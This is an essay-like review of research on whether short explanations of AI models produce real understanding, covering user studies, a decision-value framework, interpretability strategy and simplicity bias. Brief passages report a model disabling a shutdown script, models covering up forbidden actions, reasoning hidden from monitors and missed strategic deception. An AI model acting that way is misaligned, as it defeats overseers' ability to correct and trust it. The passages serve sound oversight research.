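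People can also feel that they understand something better for reasons unrelated to an explanation's content. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it. In another, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Similarly, people who hear that researchers have found the circuit for some behaviour might feel that they understand the model before reading anything about the circuit.

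### Ratings and test scores for a loan model

Chromik and colleagues ran the most direct test of the illusion with AI explanations. Participants acted as private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model predicted each applicant's risk of missing a payment. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each using some of seven facts about the applicant. Nobody could follow that many trees, so the researchers explained each prediction with Shapley values, a method from game theory.

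Shapley values explain a prediction by dividing its difference from an average among the inputs. Here the average is the 32% of applicants who defaulted. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Each explanation is short, and it is accurate in the sense that the average and the applicant's contributions add up exactly to the prediction. But the inputs interact, so the same fact can matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for another. A reader who generalises from a few applicants can easily go wrong.

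Participants saw 16 applicants at a time in a table. Red shading marked facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue shading marked facts that lowered it. Participants could also draw new sets of applicants, or make up an applicant and see the model's prediction. The researchers ran the study with 40 people in moderated video calls and 107 people who took part online on their own.

The online group first spent about five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model behaves, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how many they got right. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the model's inputs, a 4 meant they understood which inputs mattered more, and a 7 meant they understood the exact effect of each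 value and possible interactions.

| Average rating after | Online (107 people) | Moderated (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing their own account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Participants did poorly on the eight questions. Online participants got 2.66 right on average and moderated participants 2.85. Six questions had five options and two had three, so guessing would give an average of 1.86 correct answers, by the researchers' calculation. Both groups had learned something, but only enough to get about one more question right than by guessing. Two-thirds of the online participants lowered their rating when they saw their results.

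The two groups became less confident at different stages. Almost half of the moderated participants lowered their rating after writing their own account, as people had in the original experiments, but only a quarter of the online participants did. The moderated group spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 3.8 minutes online, and also spent longer writing. Online participants were more confident in their predictions despite getting slightly fewer right. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants relied on quick impressions and didn't notice the gaps in their understanding until they saw their scores. This is plausible, but the researchers also recruited the two groups differently and observed only the moderated one.

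Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how they went wrong. All six noticed that the inputs interact, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high-risk, but missed that the prediction also depended on another input. They had combined short explanations of single cases into a short explanation of the model that left out the exceptions.

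The study shows that people can feel they understand a model from explanations that barely help them predict it. It is weaker evidence that the explanations caused the overconfidence. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation. The explanations raised that rating by 0.42 points, and the test results then lowered it by 0.99. So much of the overconfidence seems to have existed before the explanations. The study also didn't include a longer explanation, such as one that described the main interactions, so it can't show whether brevity caused the overconfidence.

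### Explanations that make a system look more capable

An explanation can also change how capable people think a system is. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions about pictures. They sometimes gave a system a picture in greyscale while participants saw it in colour. They chose pictures that the system answered correctly in colour but wrongly in greyscale, so the missing colour accounted for the errors. Of 160 participants, half saw only the answers and half also saw a short explanation of each one.

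The researchers hoped that the explanations would help people spot the defect. In one example, a system had to identify the season in a picture. The picture showed summer, but the system answered "fall" and gave as its reasons that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It could not detect green, and had presumably inferred the colour because trees are usually green.

For these wrong answers, the systems' average competence ratings ranged from 1.60 to 1.91 out of 5 without explanations and from 1.88 to 2.21 with them. Some increase might be reasonable, since an explanation can show that a system recognises shapes even when it gets the answer wrong. But participants also gave higher ratings for recognising colours, the one thing the systems couldn't do. For one system, this rating rose from 1.73 to 2.36.

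The ratings were still low, because people could see that the answers were wrong. The effect might matter more in a task where the answers are harder to check. But the explanations were unfaithful as well as short, and a longer explanation that mentioned the same invisible colours could have misled people just as much. The experiment is better evidence for checking that explanations are faithful than for making them longer.

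Chatbots raise the same problem when they explain their own answers. Sarkar (2024) argues that these accounts aren't explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. A fluent paragraph of reasons may help someone check whether an answer is right, but it isn't a summary of what the model computed.

Using chatbots to learn about other subjects may also enlarge the illusion. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. One group first put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that gave preset answers, a second read the same texts directly, and a third had no materials. The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the chatbot group. That group also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that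 read the texts directly.

The chatbot group and the reading group had the same texts, so the length of the explanations can't account for the difference between them. Getting the answers from a chatbot somehow seems to have made students overconfident or less attentive. The study is fairly small, though. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation that 64 people per condition are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an illusion of the usual size when comparing separate groups, and this study had 102 students in three groups, an average of 34 per group.

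### Long explanations and confidence

Long explanations can mislead too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People were more confident when the explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate. Their confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely when the explanations were reworded to reflect how sure the model was.

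This seems to conflict with Narayanan and colleagues, whose participants gave lower ratings to longer rule lists. The results may differ because those participants had to work through the lists to answer each question, so they noticed the effort that every extra line took. Someone who only has to decide whether to believe an answer can skim the explanation and treat its length as a sign that it is thorough. Readers also differ. In research that Zemla and Corral describe, only people who enjoy thinking hard felt that they understood more as explanations became more detailed.

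The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that shorter explanations produce more false confidence. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that brevity can hide the places where an explanation would fail. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine illusions of understanding, three of which bear on short explanations: people feel insight on hearing a simple statement, believe that they can describe causes simply, and take a model that predicts well as proof that they understand the cause.

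One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. But his explanation was faulty and would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. Supporters of compression could accept this example, since Wilkenfeld's definition also requires an explanation to carry over to new cases, and Newton's didn't. But someone has to try the new cases to find that out, and the explanation can feel just as satisfying before they do.

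### What weakens the case

The illusion shrinks when people have to explain something or see their test scores, which is the most practical reply to the sceptics. In the loan study, 85% of moderated participants and 69% of online participants agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. Before staff rely on an explanation, a company could ask them to predict the model's output on a few new inputs and then show them their scores. The scores seem to be essential, because the prediction questions alone didn't lower people's ratings in either group.

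Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people rated their understanding of a political policy lower after explaining how it works, but not after listing reasons for it. By analogy, people might discover what they don't know about an AI model if they have to trace how it reached an output, but could stay just as confident if they only have to justify trusting it.

Careful thinking may help too, but the evidence is less clear. Gaviria and Corredor had college students rate their understanding of events in their country's history, some of them under time pressure and with harder patterns and syllables to memorise. These conditions didn't directly increase the illusion. In a later exploratory analysis, the illusion was larger among people who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller among people who were better at analytical thinking. So hurrying readers doesn't reliably make the illusion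 worse, although the loan study's online results might suggest that it does.

Other critics doubt that ratings drop because people lose an illusion of understanding. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz question what people base their first ratings on. If people first rate how well they can use a pen and later rate how well they can describe its insides, the two ratings measure different things. In one experiment that Zemla and Corral discuss, people asked how the parts of a pen enable it to work were better calibrated than people asked only how a pen works. A change in what people are rating can't be the whole explanation, because Rozenblit and Keil gave participants a detailed example of what they meant by understanding before the first rating, and the ratings still dropped.

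The final ratings in the loan study have a related problem. Participants gave them just after reading how many of the eight questions they had got right, so they may have been rating their score instead of their understanding. They had also just seen the correct predictions, with explanations, for those eight applicants, so if anything they knew more about the model than before, yet their ratings went down. This problem doesn't affect the test scores, which were still low, with an average of 2.66 correct answers out of 8.

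Some critics also think sceptics apply the word "illusion" too widely. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, since any explanation leaves something out. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees that explanations are always incomplete but argues that scientists can stay aware of this by treating every explanation as provisional and trying to prove it wrong. Yu (2026) adds that if a research question concerns one level of a phenomenon, leaving out the others limits the explanation's scope but does not create an illusion.

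A short explanation seems to create a false sense of understanding when people assume it covers more than it does. For example, Gao and colleagues' 12-point circuit covers only how a small model closes quotation marks. Someone who knows this isn't misled about the rest of the model, but they would be if they assumed that the circuit also explained how the model handles brackets. Researchers can reduce this risk by saying what an explanation covers and how often it fails, which adds very little to its length.

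Partial understanding can also be good enough. Zemla and Corral note that people can ride a bicycle, or work out that it won't move because the chain is loose, without fully understanding how it works. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but suggests that scientists may not be so different. Keil thinks science works anyway, partly because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. Someone overseeing an AI system might likewise need only a rough idea of how it works, provided they know when to ask a specialist.

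An explanation can increase overconfidence and still teach people something. Suppose a loan officer expects to predict 30% of a model's decisions correctly but gets only 25% right. After reading a short explanation, the officer expects to predict 80% and gets 60% right. The gap between expected and actual accuracy has grown from 5 percentage points to 20, but the officer now predicts more than twice as many decisions correctly. Whether the bank is better off depends on what the officer does with the extra confidence. If the officer used to pass difficult cases to a colleague and now decides them alone, the bank could end up with more bad loans.

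## The case for judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Supporters of the third view would judge the loan officer's explanation by whether the officer makes better loans after reading it. For them, length matters only because it affects how much a reader absorbs and how quickly.

The view is partly a reaction to disappointing results. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments which found that adding explanations to AI help did not significantly improve people's decisions. They think researchers have spent too much effort on properties such as faithfulness and users' ratings, which are only loosely connected to the purpose of explanations, and they propose measuring how much explanations improve decisions instead.

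### What an explanation is worth

Their framework starts from a decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, a probability for each, the available actions, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. In one of their examples, the state is whether a patient has a disease, and the action is whether to do a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know the state when choosing, but the researcher needs data that includes it.

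The framework then imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Without any information about the case at hand, the ideal decision-maker has to treat every case alike and gets

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

With a piece of information v about each case, the ideal decision-maker can choose a different action for each value of v and gets, on average,

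R(v) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]

The value of the information is R(v) − R₀. This is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help. Real people sometimes act on unhelpful information and make worse decisions as a result.

In an invented example, a company has to decide whether to release each of many AI models, and one in ten is defective. Releasing a defective model costs 100, holding back a sound one costs 5, and the right decision costs nothing. With a long explanation of each model's internals, reviewers flag 80% of the defective models and 10% of the sound ones. With a shorter explanation, they flag 40% of the defective models and 5% of the sound ones.

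| Policy | Loss from releasing defective models | Loss from holding sound models | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hold every model | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hold only models flagged with the long explanation | 2 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| Hold only models flagged with the short explanation | 6 | 0.225 | 6.225 |

With no explanation, the company should hold every model and accept an expected loss of 4.5 per model. The long explanation cuts this to 2.45, so it is worth 2.05. The short one is worth nothing, since the company does better by ignoring it and holding every model. If the company followed it anyway, it would lose about 1.7 more per model than with no explanation.

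With either explanation, a flagged model has a 47% chance of being defective. A model without a flag has a 2.4% chance with the long explanation and a 6.6% chance with the short one. At these costs, the company should release a model only if the chance of a defect is below about 4.8%, so it should release unflagged models only when it has the long explanation. The short explanation does contain information, since 6.6% is lower than the original 10%, but not enough to change any decision.

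If releasing a defective model meant a loss of 50 instead of 100, following the short explanation would cut the expected loss from 4.5 to about 3.2. An explanation that is worthless for one decision can therefore be useful for another. When the losses are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing explanations across the whole range of possible payoffs. In this example, the long explanation would never do worse than the short one, because deleting half of its flags at random would give exactly the short one's rates.

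That comparison assumes that reviewers notice every flag. A hurried reviewer who overlooks half of the flags in the long explanation does no better than with the short one, and at the original costs a reviewer has to notice at least 73% of them for the long explanation to be worth anything. So judging explanations by the decisions they improve can also favour shorter ones. Shortening the long explanation without changing which models reviewers flag would make it better, because reviewers would overlook less of it.

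### What the reader already knows

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has all of a model's inputs gains nothing from an explanation of the model's prediction. Software computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so it gives the decision-maker no new information. Anyone who expects explanations to help therefore assumes that people can't extract everything useful from the inputs by themselves. Defenders of compression could agree, since they also think that explanations help by making information easier to use.

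Researchers can use the proof to check how much any explanation could help before they design one. If x stands for all the inputs, R(x) − R₀ is the most anyone could gain from using them perfectly. If this is small, no explanation will help much, and researchers should study a different decision.

The next step is to find out what people can do unaided. If h is the decision that a person makes without the explanation, and z is the explanation, then

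R(h, z) − R(h)

is the value of what the explanation adds to the person's own judgement. Finally, researchers can give the explanation to a random half of participants and compare the two groups' average payoffs. Guo and colleagues call the difference the behavioural value. It can be negative.

A reader's existing knowledge can also make an explanation more valuable. Suppose the company in the example already has a safety test that flags 80% of defective models and 10% of sound ones, reducing its expected loss to 2.45. The long explanation adds nothing if it leads reviewers to flag exactly the same models, but it cuts the loss by a further 1.2 if its errors are independent of the test's. The short explanation, which was worthless alone, now cuts the loss by about 0.6 if its errors are independent too. This is because models that the test doesn't flag are now safe enough to release, and the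 short explanation helps reviewers identify a few of them that the company should hold.

An explanation can also help without containing much information about the specific case. Guo and colleagues give the example of a summary of a model's accuracy, which is the same for every case but can prompt people to rely on their own knowledge when the model is unreliable. However, someone who knows nothing about the subject or the model cannot judge whether a prediction is right, and would need an explanation that states the chance of an error.

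### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without help, people achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over always giving the same answer, so explanations could still improve their accuracy a lot. Heatmaps of influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8.

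In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative, which most people can do without help. Some of the explanations contained plenty of information about the right answer, but all except one type added almost nothing to people's own judgements. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this before the study.

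This is plausible, but the researchers made the calculation after the results were known, and for only two experiments. It also depends on how they group the reviews. Every review is unique, so an ideal decision-maker who had memorised the data would get them all right. To get a meaningful estimate, the researchers have to treat similar reviews as identical.

In the hotel experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap with those for the real heatmaps. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. This is awkward for the decision-based view, because a random heatmap is a fairly good explanation if judged by behavioural value alone. Someone who wants to know why an explanation helped still needs to check whether its content was true, and to compare it with a sham explanation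 as well as with no explanation.

Guo and colleagues also varied the length of an explanation, but they tested a language model instead of people. It had to judge whether another model's training data included toxic comments, using descriptions of that model's one to five most important sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reader could use, but the language model gained 2 percentage points in accuracy from three features and 4 points from five. The longer explanation led to better decisions, perhaps because repetition helps a reader who misses things. It is unknown whether people would also benefit from the extra features.

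### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Leading laboratories have also moved towards judging interpretability by its uses. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal workings announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that complete explanations still seem far out of reach and that the field's practical successes have come from very incomplete ones. They also think highly capable AI may arrive soon. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that should indicate progress towards a safety goal.

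Their main example of what went wrong is their own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, they tried to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features, which is close to the trade-off between length and error in the two-part code. They improved the scores but couldn't tell what the improvements were good for, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better. The prediction was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but has made them a lower priority.

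This is some of the best evidence against treating a short description as valuable in itself, but it is about how well classifiers work, not how well people understand the features.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before it could finish a set of maths problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not examine the model's internals. Their one-sentence explanation was enough to decide whether the behaviour was a sign of something worse.

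Anthropic changed direction more recently. Amodei, its chief executive, had earlier described the goal as something like an accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the interpretability team was turning towards research that would be useful sooner. One of several reasons was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. People who read only a model's text may therefore miss misbehaviour, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

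Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and the company must be able to explain the cause to the public. Lindsey also thinks the company needs interpretability to anticipate how training will affect alignment, meaning how well future models' aims match what their developers intend.

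Neither laboratory has adopted Guo and colleagues' measure. A monitor can be useful even if nobody understands the activations that trigger its alarm, and a proxy task can show that a tool works without showing that it helps the person responsible for a release. Both changes support the idea that interpretability should be useful, but they do not establish how much of that usefulness depends on people understanding explanations.

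### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act connects understanding with decisions in a similar way. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and be able to disregard it, override it, or stop the system.

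Article 14's requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and they don't require overseers to know how the system works internally. A page on where a loan model fails would probably help an overseer meet them more than a description of the model's internal circuits would. But Article 14 doesn't specify how to show that overseers understand enough, or require anyone to measure whether their decisions improve.

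The article is law, but its requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), one reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

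### Failures that nobody has listed

People who want a fuller understanding of models object that a measure tied to known tasks can miss unforeseen failures. Guo and colleagues' framework needs a list of possible states to value anything, so an explanation that reveals a fault outside the list gets no credit. Their method for uncertain payoffs doesn't solve this, because it varies the payoffs of the listed states without adding new states.

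In the release example, suppose that one model in 1,000 also has a flaw that nobody has thought of and that neither explanation helps reviewers notice. Releasing a model with this flaw costs the company 10,000. A company that follows the long explanation releases 83% of its models, so the flaw adds 0.83 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 8.3 to its expected loss per model. The total is 10.75, compared with 4.5 for holding everything. The explanation still appears to be worth 2.05 per model, but following it leaves the company 6.25 per model worse off than holding everything.

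In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric, and warns that a system that puts activations into words can make up the thoughts it is supposed to report. One commenter on the DeepMind post thinks that planning around foreseeable uses steers people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

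Full understanding may also be closer than the laboratories think. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In one well-known image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer seemed interpretable. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what they will all do together. But if the hypothesis holds up, researchers would have less reason to settle for partial explanations.

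Nanda and colleagues accept much of the objection. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways that success on a proxy task could fail to reflect progress toward the real goal. They also think some of the field should keep doing open-ended research, though they disagree among themselves about how much.

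Researchers can also turn the search for unknown faults into a task. One team gives a model a hidden goal, and another team that doesn't know the goal tries to find it. Explanations do well on this task if they reveal something the investigators weren't looking for, which is closer to what the critics want. But the first team had to think of the goal to plant it, so success is only indirect evidence that the explanations would reveal faults nobody has imagined.

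## When people prefer simple explanations, and whether the preference tracks truth

Researchers often measure how short an explanation is instead of testing whether people understand it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating AI explanations, describes parsimony as one of the most common substitutes for tests with people, though only such tests can measure interpretability itself. People do tend to judge explanations with fewer causes as better or more likely. Psychologists have mostly studied this simplicity preference using invented diseases. If the preference usually leads people to the true explanation, a reader's liking for a short account of a model is some evidence for that account, but otherwise it only reflects the reader's taste.

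### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien, Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. A second causes only sore minttels, and a third only purple spots. Nothing else causes either symptom, so Treda has either the first disease or both of the others. The made-up names kept students from relying on medical knowledge.

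In the first experiment, students in one group knew nothing about how common the diseases were, and 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Asked why, 39% said it was more probable, 39% said one disease was enough to explain the symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity. The single disease is a sensible guess if the diseases are about equally rare, because having one rare disease is more likely than having two.

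In the second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, so they didn't have to guess how common each one was. The disease that causes both symptoms always affected 50 aliens, but the numbers for the other two varied across eight groups of students. A third experiment used four of the same sets of odds with another 108 students, who watched slides of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading the numbers. The slides showed 75 aliens for each disease.

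| Aliens with each of the other two diseases (of 750) | Odds, one disease to two | Chose one disease after reading numbers | Chose one disease after watching slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 195 and 214 | 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 268 and 280 | 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 610 and 620 | 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

The odds in the last row come from the disease frequencies. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both of the other two diseases (750 × 610/750 × 620/750), compared with 50 who have the single disease. Having the two diseases is therefore about ten times as likely as having the one, yet about two in five students chose the single disease.

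Lombrozo's analysis suggests that students adjusted to the disease frequencies about as much as an ideal reasoner would, but started out treating one disease as roughly four times as likely as two (with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6). Two diseases therefore had to be about four times as likely as one before students were equally willing to choose them. In terms of description length, a factor of four is a 2-bit penalty for the extra cause. That penalty would be reasonable if nobody knew the frequencies, but the frequencies already account for how unlikely it is to have two diseases, so the students in effect penalized the second disease twice.

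Lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain this well. In the second experiment, 69% of students correctly solved a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two-disease explanation.

The third experiment also asked students to estimate how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens on the slides had the disease that causes both symptoms. When two diseases were twice as likely as one, students who chose two estimated 8% on average, and those who chose one estimated 19%. When two were ten times as likely, the averages were 10% and 29%. The groups were small, and the second gap isn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference is clear when the results are combined. The students who chose one disease didn't overestimate the other two diseases in this way. Lombrozo concludes that they had probably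 committed to the simple explanation first and then remembered its cause as more common than it was.

The preference is easy to weaken by telling people how often the diseases occur together. In a fourth experiment, the two-disease explanation was about one and a half times as likely as the single disease. In the earlier experiment, 61% of students given only the separate frequencies had chosen one disease. When Lombrozo added that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much smaller effect, with 46% still choosing one disease. Students seem to have used simplicity in place of a probability they would otherwise have had to work out.

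### The causes people count

In these experiments, the simpler explanation had fewer causes in total and also fewer unexplained causes. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) separated these two measures of simplicity. In one of its examples, a patient is tired and losing weight. Insomnia and loss of appetite would account for the symptoms, and depression can cause both insomnia and loss of appetite. The explanation that includes depression has three causes, of which only depression is unexplained. The explanation without it has two causes, both unexplained.

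They tested the difference with alien diseases. When one disease could cause two others, which together produced the symptoms, 83% of participants preferred the explanation with all three diseases. In another version, one disease could cause a second, which produced the symptoms. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and 44% of participants chose the longer one, not significantly different from half. If people simply wanted fewer causes, they would have preferred the shorter explanation in both versions.

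That analysis included only 36 people, but a second experiment gave similar results with 291 people, who also saw how often the diseases occurred together. People chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than its frequency justified, as if they had started out giving it a 69% chance of being right. When the explanations had the same number of unexplained causes, people roughly followed the frequencies. About half of those recruited failed checks of whether they understood the instructions, though the main results held when the researchers relaxed these checks.

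Pacer and Lombrozo then tested whether choosing an explanation changes what people remember. Some participants estimated the frequencies before choosing an explanation, and others afterwards. Among people who chose the explanation with one unexplained cause when the evidence didn't favour it, those who chose before estimating distorted the frequencies more. This is stronger evidence than Lombrozo had before that committing to an explanation can itself distort memory.

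The preference was also stronger when the unexplained cause more reliably produced its effects. In one version, 18 of the 19 aliens with the root disease also had both diseases it could cause, and in another only 18 of 39 did. People were more likely to choose the explanation with the root disease in the first version, even though the root disease was equally common among aliens with these symptoms in both versions. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people like reliable root causes because they compress a lot of useful information. Someone who knows about such a cause can predict its effects and prevent several of them by acting on one thing. This supports the compression view, but people seem to care about what a description lets them predict and change as well as its length, and the shortest program that reproduces some data may contain no causal information.

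Researchers usually measure a circuit by counting its parts or connections. But if people judge simplicity by counting unexplained causes, one circuit could seem much simpler than another with the same number of parts. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 Small circuit, for example, the main groups of heads form a chain, so a reader who can follow it doesn't have to accept each of the 26 heads as a separate fact. A diagram that left out the early heads would have fewer parts but leave more unexplained.

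This is an inference from experiments about diseases, and networks differ because every activation follows from the input and the weights. The number of unexplained causes in a network therefore depends on where the researcher chooses to start the explanation. A researcher could also make a circuit look simple by calling a large group of parts a single cause. Pacer and Lombrozo acknowledge a similar problem, which is that something people count as one cause may be complicated inside.

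### Why one cause appeals

One reason is that people forget to consider which causes are absent. If "Treda has the single disease" leaves open whether Treda also has others, the odds in the last row of the table are 10 to 1 in favour of two diseases. If it means that Treda has only that disease, fewer than 2 aliens fit the description, compared with about 471 who have only the other two. The odds are then about 290 to 1, because few aliens on this planet have neither of the common diseases.

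Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this idea in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, using scenarios such as an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. One fault causes both problems, and two other faults cause one each. The options stated explicitly which faults were absent. If each fault occurs independently with probability p, the odds of the one-fault explanation against the two-fault explanation are

p(1 − p)² : p²(1 − p), or (1 − p) : p

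One fault is therefore four times as likely as two when each fault occurs in 20% of clocks, but two are four times as likely as one when each occurs in 80%. Someone reasoning correctly would favour one fault in the first case and would favour two just as strongly in the second.

On average, participants favoured one fault whether faults were rare or common. When they judged what had caused the clock's problems, on a scale from −5 to 5 where positive numbers meant favouring one fault, the average was 1.84 for rare faults and 1.13 for common ones. Among the 96 people whose pattern of answers the researchers could classify, 43% favoured one fault in both cases and only 14% switched between the two cases as they should have.

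Later experiments reduced the bias by making people consider whether the other causes were absent. In one scenario, workers had used exactly four ounces of oil to refill a factory's machines. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. Filling all three would take eight, so anyone who thinks A was filled has to consider whether B and C were.

Probability can't account for the whole preference, though. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to rate explanations of alien symptoms on 100-point scales. Some people rated how probable the explanations were, and others rated how satisfying they were. The researchers adjusted for how common people thought the diseases were and how reliably they thought the diseases caused the symptoms. Explanations citing one disease still scored about 28 points higher on both scales than those citing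 more than one. In a second study, the researchers gave participants figures for how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. The advantage fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction.

Studies of AI explanations often ask people how satisfying an explanation is. A high rating may partly reflect a preference for simplicity that persists even when people have the information they need to judge whether the explanation is true.

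Sehl, Friedman and Denison think people prefer simple explanations because of a general preference for efficiency. *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that their seven experiments, with 2,820 participants, compared simple and complex ways of producing an outcome. Some participants judged which was more appealing as an explanation of the outcome, and others judged which was more appealing as a way to bring it about. Both groups preferred the simple option when they had no statistics. When they were told how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often shrank and reversed in both groups. If people judge explanations much as they judge plans, they may like a short explanation because it seems to accomplish a lot with little, whether or not it is true.

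People may also like explanations because they are easy to think about. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that biased judgments changed as people repeatedly saw similar scenarios, even though the number of causes stayed the same, and suggests that ease of processing may be the reason. If so, researchers could make an explanation more appealing by improving its layout or giving readers practice, without changing the information it gives about the model.

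### When people prefer more causes

When judging everyday explanations, people can prefer the more complex ones. Zemla, Sloman and two colleagues studied explanations from the internet, many from a Reddit forum where people ask for things to be explained as if they were five years old. Explanations that people rated as more complex also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of .49, according to Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017). The researchers had expected the opposite. The reported p-value of .03 implies only about 20 data points, so the true correlation could be considerably weaker or stronger.

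The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* notes that two sources of complexity, the number of mechanisms and the amount of detail, contributed to the ratings. Perceived expertise also mattered, so people may have liked some complex explanations because the writers seemed to know more. But in a controlled follow-up, which the society describes in *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, people still preferred explanations with two mechanisms to those with one.

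This preference for explanations with more causes can be reasonable when causes don't always produce their effects. For example, suppose two mechanisms are each present in 90% of cases, and each has a 60% chance of raising university fees when present. If they occur and act independently, fees have an 84% chance of rising when both are present. The chance that fees rise with only the first mechanism present is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 5.4%, while the chance that they rise with both present is 0.81 × 0.84, or 68%. The explanation with both mechanisms is therefore more than 12 times as likely. If each mechanism is present in only 10% of cases, the explanation with just the first is more than 6 times as likely. Many everyday events probably have common and unreliable causes, whereas the diseases in Lombrozo's study always produced their symptoms.

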